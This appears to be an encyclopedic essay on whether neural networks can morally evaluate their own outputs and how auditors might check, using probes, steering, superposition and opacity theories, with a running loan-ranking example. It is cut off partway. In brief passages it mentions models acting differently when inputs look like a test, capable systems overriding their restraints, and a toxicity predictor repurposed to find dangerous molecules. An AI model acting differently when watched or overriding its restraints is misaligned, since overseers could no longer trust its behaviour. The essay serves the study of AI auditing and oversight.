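# Moral self-evaluation in deep networks and the limits of auditing opaque models

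## What does it mean for a network to judge its own output morally?

Moral self-evaluation, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a system's assessment of its own outputs or actions by moral standards. Whether a deep neural network can do this is a question for machine ethics, the field that studies how machines might take moral considerations into account. Whether outsiders could check that it does is largely a question for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it reaches its results. The two questions are hard to separate because nobody writes down the rules that a modern AI system follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, without recording a reason for any of them. A bank or regulator that wants to know whether such a system weighs right and wrong therefore has to find out indirectly.

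### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers x and returns a list of numbers y, so that y = f(x). A picture goes in as the brightness of each pixel, a loan application as the applicant's income, debts and so on. The function consists of simpler functions nested inside one another, which the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes as

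f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))).

Each inner function is a layer, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. A layer computes each of its output numbers by multiplying every incoming number by a weight, adding up the products and a constant, and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. These outputs, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the network's input.

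The weights start out random. Engineers choose a training objective, usually a formula for how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The computer then works through examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂error/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The examples specify only the final output. Another textbook chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, points out that the training data contains no instructions for the layers in between, which is why people call them hidden layers. Nobody has told any number in the middle of the network to stand for anything, moral or otherwise.

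One worked example in *Feedforward Neural Networks* is a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 512 units and ten outputs, with about 407,000 weights in total. After seeing 60,000 training images roughly five times each, it labelled 97.0% of 10,000 new images correctly. Its makers trained this single-task network from scratch on one objective, and it does nothing else.

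A language model gets its weights by the same kind of procedure on a far larger scale. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in large bodies of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Today's language models fit what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about the assessment, efforts to improve such systems increasingly concentrate on "post-training", the refinement that follows the initial training. Unlike the digit reader, which accepts only pixels, a language model accepts typed questions from anyone, including questions about fairness.

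### The object level and the meta-level

Suppose a bank trains a network on its past loans. The inputs are an applicant's income, debts, years in work and postcode, and the output is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will repay. The bank ranks applicants by this score. Suppose also that lenders long refused ordinary credit to one district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, so the bank's records show few repaid loans from there. A woman from that district may now rank far below a man from elsewhere with the same income and debts.

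At the object level, the network produces the score, y = f(x). The meta-level task is to assess that score, which means deciding whether the network should produce this ranking at all, whether the software should show it to a loan officer, and whether the officer should act on it. One can write this assessment as a second function, v = g(x, y, c), where v is a moral verdict and c is the circumstances in which somebody will use y. The circumstances matter because the same ranking can deserve different verdicts. A researcher measuring discrimination has a good reason to produce it, but an officer who turns the woman down because of it does her an injustice.

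Checking an output's accuracy is different from judging it morally, though the two are easily confused. The bank can check its scores against later repayments, but a ranking could predict repayment very well and still be unfair to the woman from the district. A network could therefore estimate its own error rate perfectly without making any moral judgement.

*Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that a plain feedforward network, such as the ranker, has no connections that feed its outputs back into the model. The calculation ends with the output y, so any assessment of y has to come from a second calculation or from processing in the layers before y. A language model, however, writes one token at a time, and the surrounding software adds each token to the input for the next. The model's earlier text is therefore among its inputs when it produces later text. This makes self-assessment possible,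 although access to an output is not enough to count as judging it.

A meta-level assessment, in which the ranker judges its own rankings, needs a moral framework, a set of principles or considerations from which verdicts on particular cases can follow. The bank might adopt the principle that it will not disadvantage applicants for their ethnic origin. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) argue in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* that building a framework into a system makes it easier to trust, because people can then compare the system's outputs with what the framework implies. People can ask whether the ranker assesses its own rankings even if they disagree about metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are (whether they state facts, for example, or express attitudes). Metaethics matters here only when somebody asks whether the framework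 itself is correct.

### Four grades of moral self-evaluation

A claim that a system "checks its own outputs" could mean at least four things, which differ in how much they ask of the network:

1. Filtering: a separate component blocks or alters the output.
2. Stating: the system can state a moral verdict on its output when someone asks.
3. Representing: the system's activations carry such a verdict without anyone asking.
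4. Acting: that verdict changes what the system does, because of the morally relevant facts.

The bank gets to grade 1 by placing a small program between the ranker and the loan officer. The program compares the share of applicants above the cut-off in each district and holds back any ranking where the gap exceeds a set limit. This may do a lot of good, and anyone with access to the program can inspect it. But the ranker's weights are unchanged, and the moral thinking was done by whoever chose the limit. The arrangement counts as *self*-evaluation only if the ranker and the program are treated as one system, because the ranker alone does not assess its output. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), was wary of relying on such arrangements in very capable machines. He reasoned that if future systems might want to override their restraints, moral propensities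 should be part of their foundations and not "add-ons".

The ranker cannot reach grade 2 because it outputs only a score. Suppose the bank replaces it with a language model that reads the applications and writes a ranked list. An employee asks whether the list is fair, and the model replies that it is not, because it appears to penalise people from one district. This reply is enough for grade 2, but it does not show where the criticism came from. The model may have written the list with no trace of the objection in its activations, and produced the criticism only when asked, using patterns from the many texts about lending and discrimination in its training data.

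For grade 3, the verdict has to be present while the model is writing the list, which means that some feature of its activations differs reliably between unfair rankings and fair ones. Researchers look for such features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The feature has to track whether the model's own list is unfair. A feature that tracks the topic of discrimination would respond just as strongly to a fair ranking of the same applicants if their files mentioned the subject, and one that tracks wrongdoing in general might respond because an applicant's former landlord cheated her.

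Grade 4 requires the verdict to affect what the model does. The model might rank the woman beside the man with the same finances, decline to hand over the list, or tell the bank about the problem unprompted. It also has to do this *because of* the unfairness. A model that becomes careful whenever its instructions contain the word "discrimination", or whenever the files look like a test, would often behave the same way for the wrong reason. Changing one thing at a time helps to distinguish these cases. If the postcode turns out to mark a district that floods every few years, and has no connection to ethnic origin, the objection should weaken or disappear. If somebody rewords the files without changing the facts, the objection should remain. Researchers can also use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations and watching whether its behaviour changes.

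Despite the numbering, the grades are only partly cumulative. A bank can add a filter to a network that meets none of the other grades. A fluent language model could state verdicts without anything in its activations corresponding to them while it works. Conversely, a network that cannot use language could in principle represent the unfairness of its own scores, even though nobody could ask it about them. The only firm dependence is that acting on a verdict requires representing it, since the verdict has to exist before it can change anything.

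### Where the older classifications fit

Philosophers were sorting machines by their moral capacities well before language models existed. The scheme that later writers cite most often comes from James H. Moor of Dartmouth College, who set it out in 2006. As Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, explains, the weakest kind of ethical agent is an ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The bank's ranker already qualifies. The three stronger kinds are these:

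- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a resolution when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents make ethical judgements too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

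An implicit agent needs at most grade 1, and often not even that. If the bank deletes the postcode column before training, it builds an ethical consideration into the design, but the resulting ranker makes no moral evaluation.

The explicit agent is harder to place, because Moor describes it in two ways that require different grades. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which requires grade 4. Two years earlier, however, Moor accepted an agent that has general ethical principles or at least acts as if it had them. Acting as if one had principles requires only outward behaviour, not any particular internal verdict. His proposed test also relies on behaviour. He would ask the robot to justify its decisions, and if its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would count it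 as competent in that area of ethics. A system at grade 2 could pass, whether or not persuasive answers amount to moral reasoning. Moor agreed that evidence from a machine's design and physical makeup was important, but he thought the overall appraisal went better at the level of beliefs, desires and goals.

None of the four grades requires full ethical agency. Moor compared machine ethics to chess, which a program can play well without consciousness as long as it receives adequate information and processes it well. He saw no need to settle whether machines could be conscious before studying how well they handle ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the value of Moor's categories to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

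Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen proposed the other influential scheme in their book *Moral Machines*. It places technologies along two dimensions, which Yale Scientific describes as autonomy (what the technology has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what inputs it can use to make decisions). A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy, since it can turn on a furnace, but it is sensitive only to temperature. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Wallach called the lowest level operational morality, where the designers more or less know the situations a system will meet and program its responses in advance. Functional morality becomes necessary once designers can no longer predict what the system will do. According to an article in Philosophy Now, the machine then has to process a range of moral considerations when choosing an action. Full moral agency lies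 beyond that, and Wallach tries to play it down as speculative.

Operational morality corresponds to grade 1, with the same proviso as for Moor's implicit agents. Functional morality seems to require grade 4, since moral considerations have to affect what the machine selects. Wallach mainly has in mind evaluation before the act, when a robot compares its options, though he also thought it desirable for a system to evaluate its actions and learn from past mistakes. Both kinds of evaluation belong to the meta-level. Distinguishing functional morality from full agency also makes objections easier to assess. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that sceptics about machine ethics do not always make clear which of the two they think impossible. An argument that networks lack consciousness may rule out full agency without ruling out any of the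 four grades.

Neither scheme has a separate place for grade 3, probably because their authors had little need for one. Moor mentioned neural networks as a possible route to ethical knowledge, but suggested in 2009 that the best route might be a large hand-written script. In such a script, one can point to the line that works out whether an action is forbidden and the line that uses the result, but a trained network has no such lines. *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a small example with three on/off inputs and eleven weights. The network has to return the second input if the first is on and the third input if it is off. A person can choose the weights so that each hidden unit has a plain meaning. Training produced quite different weights, which gave the right output to within 1%, but the textbook says it is difficult to explain why they work.

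For each grade, we can ask whether a network can reach it and whether an outsider could tell. For a filter, reading the program answers both questions. Asking a system for a verdict shows that it can state one, but perhaps nothing more. For the last two grades, the answers to the two questions can differ. A network might represent the unfairness of its own ranking without anyone being able to demonstrate it. It might also behave exactly as if it represented that unfairness while its outputs depended on something else. Vijayaraghavan and Badea consider the second question for "black box" moral agents, whose internal reasoning nobody can see. They note that a machine that had memorised enough varied moral answers would pass any test that examined only inputs and outputs.

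## Why can moral reasons not be read directly from a network's numbers?

Suppose the bank gives a regulator its ranker's training data, software and every weight. The regulator can now reproduce any score exactly and record every activation. She wants to know whether the woman from the minority district ranked low because of her ethnic origin. The answer depends only on the numbers she has, but she cannot look it up because the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

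### No concept has a place of its own

The rule for adjusting the weights refers only to the error, not to fairness, ethnic origin or any other concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If some mixture of income, postcode and years at one address predicts repayment, the weights may come to track that mixture, even if no one has a word for it. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, which recur across many inputs but have no natural description in human terms.

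The error also doesn't depend on where in a layer a concept ends up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument for this. If a layer's activations h go straight into the next layer's weights W, the next layer computes Wh. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, the two changes cancel, since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, and the network gives the same output for every input. But the numbers in the layer can now be very different. If the regulator compared the two versions number by number, she might conclude that they had nothing in common, although they treat every applicant identically.

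The argument does not cover layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. In those layers, a single number (a "neuron") is more likely to match a single concept, and some neurons in image networks respond to one recognisable feature, such as a curve. This seems to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* describes a typical case, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

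The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so one feature looks a little like several others. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input.

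Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks that had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. "Important" here means only that errors on the feature count heavily in the training objective. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

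During training, a network may never learn to represent a moral concept, may represent it in dimensions shared with other concepts (superposition), or may give it its own dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training measures a feature's importance only by its effect on the error. Unfair treatment of one small district affects few of the bank's records and adds little to the error, so it is unlikely to get a clean direction.

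It is uncertain how far these results carry over to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without any overlap between feature directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two perpendicular feature directions turned by 45 degrees, after which both neurons respond to both features. Either way, the regulator cannot go through the neurons one at a time and write down what each means.

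### Three features in two dimensions

An example small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. Imagine a layer with two neurons that has to represent three features of a text, namely whether it is about harm, medicine or football. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- harm = (0.87, 0.5)
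- medicine = (−0.87, 0.5)
- football = (0, −1)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions for whatever the text contains. We measure how much harm is in the activation by multiplying it by the harm direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. For a text about medicine, this gives (−0.87 × 0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5), or about −0.5.

| The text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along "harm" |
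|---|---|---|---|
| harm | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| medicine | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| football | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| harm and medicine | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron has the value 0.5 for both harm and medicine, so someone looking at that neuron alone could not tell a text about injuring somebody from one about treating them. The reading along the harm direction distinguishes harm much better, since it is 1 for harm and −0.5 for each of the other two features. If every text contained just one feature, replacing the negative readings with zero would recover all three features perfectly, as Shi and colleagues point out.

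Texts that mix topics are harder to interpret. A text about harm and medicine gives 0.5, the same as a text with half as much harm and no medicine. A text about all three topics produces the same activation as a text about none of them, so no method could distinguish those two from the activation alone. This matters for ethics because moral cases are usually mixtures. If the regulator sets an alarm for readings above 0.75, the alarm will catch a plain assault but miss a surgeon who operates without consent, because the medical content lowers the reading.

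In general, if fⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ is its direction (with length 1), the reading for feature i is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so each overlap wᵢ·wⱼ can be much smaller than in the triangle, but there may be a great many of them. And nobody gives the regulator a list of the directions. She has to estimate them from the network's activations or its weights.

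Interference also affects the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard this as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to understanding the model more broadly. A regulator would need the broader understanding because she is also concerned with people who have not yet applied for a loan.

### Reading and intervening

Interpretability researchers have two basic operations for working with directions. The first is reading, for which they use a probe:

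score = w·h + b.

Here h is the activation, w is a direction and b is a constant that sets the threshold. To build a probe for unfairness, a researcher might collect a thousand rankings, have people label each as fair or unfair, and record the network's activations for each. A standard fitting procedure then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups, and the researcher tests the probe on rankings that were not used in the fitting. The regulator's alarm was a probe of this form, with the harm direction as w and −0.75 as b.

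The second operation is intervening. Steering replaces the activation with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction to strengthen or weaken, and the number α sets how far to go. If v is the harm direction and α is 1, steering the medicine text changes its activation from (−0.87, 0.5) to (0, 1). The harm reading rises from −0.5 to 0.5, as intended. But the reading along the medicine direction drops from 1 to 0.5, which nobody asked for.

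A probe can detect a concept with high accuracy even if that concept is not one of the network's reasons for its output. Suppose the next layer in the example has a single neuron, which computes −0.5h₁ + 0.87h₂. For a text about harm, the two terms are −0.43 and +0.43, which cancel. This happens however much harm the text contains, and adding harm to any other text also leaves the result unchanged. A probe can therefore read harm from h₁ and h₂ even though the network's output does not depend on it. Barez and colleagues warn that real activations can carry unused information like this from earlier processing.

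A probe can also score well by tracking the wrong property. If all the unfair rankings in the bank's collection came from a branch with longer application forms, w may track the length of the form instead of unfairness. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its score is very weak evidence that the network represents unfairness.

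A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two features are stored in one number, and any linear probe recovers at most half of each feature's variance. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers nearly all of it once the features are rare enough.

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, one has to interfere. In one such test, amnesic probing, researchers remove everything that lies along the probe's direction:

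h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.

This is the same as steering along w by exactly the amount that brings w·h to zero. If a language model objected to unfair lists before the removal and stops objecting afterwards, the removed information probably contributed to the objection, but changing one direction can disturb others, as the medicine text showed. If the model still objects, the result is even less clear, since the same information may also have been somewhere else in the model. Researchers have also found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal. The same cautions apply to any report of a moral feature inside a language model.

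### Which kind of opacity blocks a moral audit?

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep its system secret, people may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the mathematics may not match the way humans reason and interpret. The bank's own staff could always examine the ranker despite its secrecy, and *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?* (García-Martín and Lavesson, 2017) makes the same point about companies generally. The regulator has dealt with secrecy by getting the files, and she can deal with lack of skill by hiring an expert, but the mismatch remains even for an expert with full access.

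In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected do not know how the system reached its result but the institution could find out, "standard" if the experts do not know either, and "deep" if nobody could possibly know, even with the best efforts. Müller argues that deep opacity arises because no one can say what people will be able to learn from a set of supposedly anonymous records once somebody combines it with another set or invents a new method of analysis. This is a serious problem for privacy, and it means that the bank cannot promise that its remaining columns hold no trace of ethnic origin. But it does not prevent anyone from finding out why the system produced yesterday's ranking.

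Another distinction, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adopts from Anders Søgaard, is between *training opacity* and *inference opacity*. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to these particular weights. Small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the result. With inference opacity, experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. A regulator can tolerate training opacity, because if she establishes that the ranker marks people down for their ethnic origin, she does not need to know which old loans led it to do so. Inference opacity blocks the moral audit, and it is roughly the same obstacle as Burrell's mismatch and Müller's standard opacity.

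The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes between knowing what algorithm a system follows as a whole (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened on a particular run (run transparency). With "full access", the regulator can read the program and log every number from the run, but she still lacks functional transparency, because the interesting part of the algorithm is in the trained weights and nobody has written it down in a form that people can follow.

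Interpretability can help an auditor find the cause of a decision, but even complete success against inference opacity would leave the auditor to judge whether that cause justified the decision. Müller points out that someone who asks "why?" after a refused credit application wants a justification, which a list of causes does not provide. Suppose the regulator proves that the postcode took 0.2 off the woman's score. She now knows a cause, but whether it was a good reason depends on whether the postcode stood for flood risk or for ethnic origin, and on what a bank owes its applicants.

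### Does it matter if nobody can see the reasons?

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations, in which a second program examines the inputs and outputs of an opaque model and produces an approximate account of how it works. Rudin argues that such an account must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, it would be equivalent to that model and could replace it.

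An explanation of a model can be wrong in the cases that matter morally. Describing the ranker as "income minus debts" might reproduce its scores for 98 applicants in 100, but the two it gets wrong might both live in the woman's district. A points table would be safer, because if it took off 20 points for her postcode, she could see this and object.

Rudin's advice seems right for a loan decision, which rests on a handful of facts. But while a points table shows the bank's reasons, people still have to judge whether those reasons are morally sound. And nobody knows how to write such a table for a language model that answers any question a customer types. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to train networks with fewer active connections, so that their concepts are easier to separate, but researchers are still developing this approach.

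The bioethicist Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it did. London concludes that careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on similarly practical grounds. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced it. They also report contrary evidence, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained networks.

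This defence works well for lesions because there is a fact to test against. But no later event reveals that a ranking of loan applicants was unfair, so a test of moral reliability has to compare the system with human judgements, which may be mistaken or in conflict. Testing can still reveal a lot. García-Martín and Lavesson describe a model that sorted user names into real and fake with 95% accuracy overall but only 50% on names from outside American culture, a gap that could be found without looking inside the model. Such tests can show that a system treats groups differently, which is often the most urgent thing to know. They are weaker evidence of why it does so, and therefore of what it will do in situations the testers did not anticipate.

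In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object instead that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard, since human decision-makers cannot fully explain their own thinking either. In moral cases, much of the support for this argument comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionism. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt proposed that a moral judgement usually comes from a quick intuition, and that the reasoning comes afterwards, largely to persuade other people. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception. Many people condemn them at once, find that the story rules out each harm they mention, and still condemn them without being able to say why.

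If Haidt is right, a loan officer may decide first and find reasons afterwards, and a language model's stated reasons can also fail to match what produced its answer. This similarity is a poor reason to trust the model, because it is at least as good a reason to check the loan officer, and societies do check people when a lot is at stake. Müller notes that the demand for justification varies with context and becomes very strict in legal decisions. Haidt's account also allows reasons to have some effect, because one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. An officer who has said in public that postcodes should not count is under some pressure to act accordingly next time, whereas a model's statement creates no such pressure unless its developers have arranged for it to affect later outputs.

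Zerilli and colleagues are more convincing about how much to demand. A regulator can reasonably ask for evidence that the woman's score would have been the same if her ethnic origin alone had been different. She doesn't need an account of every weight, just as no tribunal asks an employer for a complete record of the activity in a manager's brain.

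## Could a system trained on one task judge its own findings?

A regulator who has all of a network's numbers still cannot read moral reasons off them. If the network does only one job, such as ranking loan applicants, there may be no moral reasons to find. The philosopher Bruce Long made a similar argument in 2020 in *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. He wrote that deep learning systems fit curves to examples and usually have no internal model of the data's subject matter that they could inspect. A medical network can learn from old records that patients on a certain drug tend to recover. But without an internal model, it cannot work out what would happen if doctors changed the treatment (an intervention), or what would have happened if they had chosen another one (a counterfactual).

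The post concludes only that such systems are far from human-level intelligence. Long connected this to ethics in a reply to a reader's comment, where he suspected that a machine able to "do" ethics would need some kind of map that it could at least partly inspect. His suspicion makes sense, because judging whether the bank should turn the woman down requires asking what will happen to her if it does, and whether she would have ranked higher had she lived elsewhere. A network that cannot handle questions of this kind cannot judge its own ranking.

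Another reader asked Long what evidence he had for his premise. Researchers have since looked inside several single-task networks, and in some of them they found the kind of model he thought was missing.

### Networks that model a game

The best-known case is a network that continues lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the network was given no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbours. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time, and afterwards 0.01%. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training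 data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than probes on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh of the eight layers, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the calculation continue. The predicted moves now fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had done nothing.

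*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a philosophical account from 2026, uses Othello as a case of a system that learns a hidden model of its subject. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board from the system's internal state if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers had picked the wrong categories, and a regulator looking for "unfairness" could make the same mistake. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

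Another network goes further and revises its own plans. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings traced paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the activations first encoded an obvious short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers changed the plan in the activations, the network's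 moves changed too.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations changed the direction as intended in 49.3% of cases and produced at least one workable alternative direction in 82.5%. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how the network discards a bad route. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread backwards along the planned path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. When the researchers erased the long-term information in the 59 groups of activations that carry plans, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 groups reduced it by 10.5%.

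There are limits to what these networks have learned. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that the Othello network also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its model of the board explains only part of its behaviour. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the Sokoban network compares the value of rival plans. They found none, but had low confidence in this negative result.

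Even so, Long's premise does not hold for deep learning in general. "What if I push this box left?" is a question about an intervention, and the Sokoban network evaluates such interventions thousands of times. It is debatable whether this counts as inspecting a model, and a reader of Long's post doubted that people introspect either when they think through a counterfactual. But the network stores a plan and does further calculations on it, and it is hard to see why moral evaluation would need more direct access than that.

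The network has no moral criteria to apply. Suppose it controls a warehouse robot, and a worker has fallen asleep on a square that the camera image shows as floor. The network will drop a route that runs into a wall, but not one that runs over the worker.

### What the objective, the output and the input leave out

A better argument against single-task networks is based on how they are trained. In the version of Sokoban used by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network loses 0.1 points for every step, gains one for putting a box on a target, loses one for taking it off and gains ten for finishing. Only these rewards affect its weights, and none of them concerns right and wrong.

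The lack of a reward for moral judgment does not prove much by itself, since nobody rewarded the Othello network for representing the board either. It learned to represent the board because the legal moves depend on where the discs are. But training does not encourage a network to make distinctions that are irrelevant to its objective. The ranker is trained to predict repayment, so if two applicants are equally likely to repay, reducing its error does not require treating them differently, even if one is a poor risk because she gambles and the other because lenders refused her family ordinary credit for decades.

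Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, observed something like this with Othello. They assigned arbitrary labels to board positions, gave trained networks a few examples, and had them label the rest. A network that represented the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should generally keep different positions apart. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves, as their original task had required. The researchers found the same weakness in a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces between planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between datasets.

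A single-task network can still represent a morally important fact if the fact helps with the task. The ranker may well represent ethnic origin, because it predicts repayment in the bank's records. But the ranker would then use that information to move the woman down the list, which is very different from treating it as an objection to the ranking.

The ranker's single-number output is also a problem. Even if some pattern in the activations happened to correspond to "this is unfair", it could only raise or lower the score, and a loan officer who saw 0.4 instead of 0.6 would not know that the score reflected an objection. Engineers can solve this by adding another output, so it is not a fundamental obstacle.

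A network's activations are not enough to judge its output when the moral verdict depends on circumstances missing from the input. Suppose the network receives the same input x under two sets of circumstances, c₁ and c₂. Its output f(x) is the same in both cases, and so are the activations in every layer, because they depend only on x. Any verdict k(x) computed from those activations is therefore also the same. If the output is acceptable in c₁ but wrong in c₂, k(x) must be mistaken in one of the two cases.

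More layers, more training data or a better probe would not help, because the numbers do not differ between the cases. Suppose that 100 people request the same ranking and three of them will use it to discriminate. The most accurate option is to judge every request "acceptable", which is right in 97% of cases but misses all three discriminatory uses.

A small drug-discovery company encountered this in practice. Its researchers used software that predicted how toxic a molecule would be so that they could avoid dangerous ones. They first thought about misuse when they were invited to a security conference. In 2022 they reported that the predictions could also be used to find dangerous molecules. They worked only on a computer and made none of the molecules. In this case, x is the molecule, y is the predicted toxicity and c is the purpose of whoever reads the prediction. The prediction is the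 same whether that person wants to discard the molecule or make it, and a more accurate prediction is more useful for both purposes.

Only the researchers had misgivings. They admitted that, in decades of building such models to improve health, they had never thought of the possibility. They felt that even running the exercise was morally doubtful, and they planned to restrict access to their models. That was sensible, because controlling who can use a prediction changes c, which no change to the predictor could do.

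Making the circumstances part of the input works only if users are honest. The bank could add a field for the purpose of the ranking, so that the two cases no longer share x, but a dishonest user will enter the same purpose as everybody else, and the inputs will be identical again. The argument does not apply when an output is wrong regardless of who uses it, because the verdict then does not depend on c.

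It also does not show that people have a faculty that machines lack. A chemist who receives only a list of molecules cannot tell what it is for, but she can ask, or refuse to continue until somebody tells her. The toxicity predictor cannot ask, but a language model can, and it may also have a long conversation to draw on. On this argument, a moral judge needs access to the circumstances, and the design of a typical single-task network gives it none.

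### When moral judgement is the task

Developers can also train a network specifically to make moral judgements. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) did this in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, using a network of about 104,000 weights, small enough to study in detail. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not stop.

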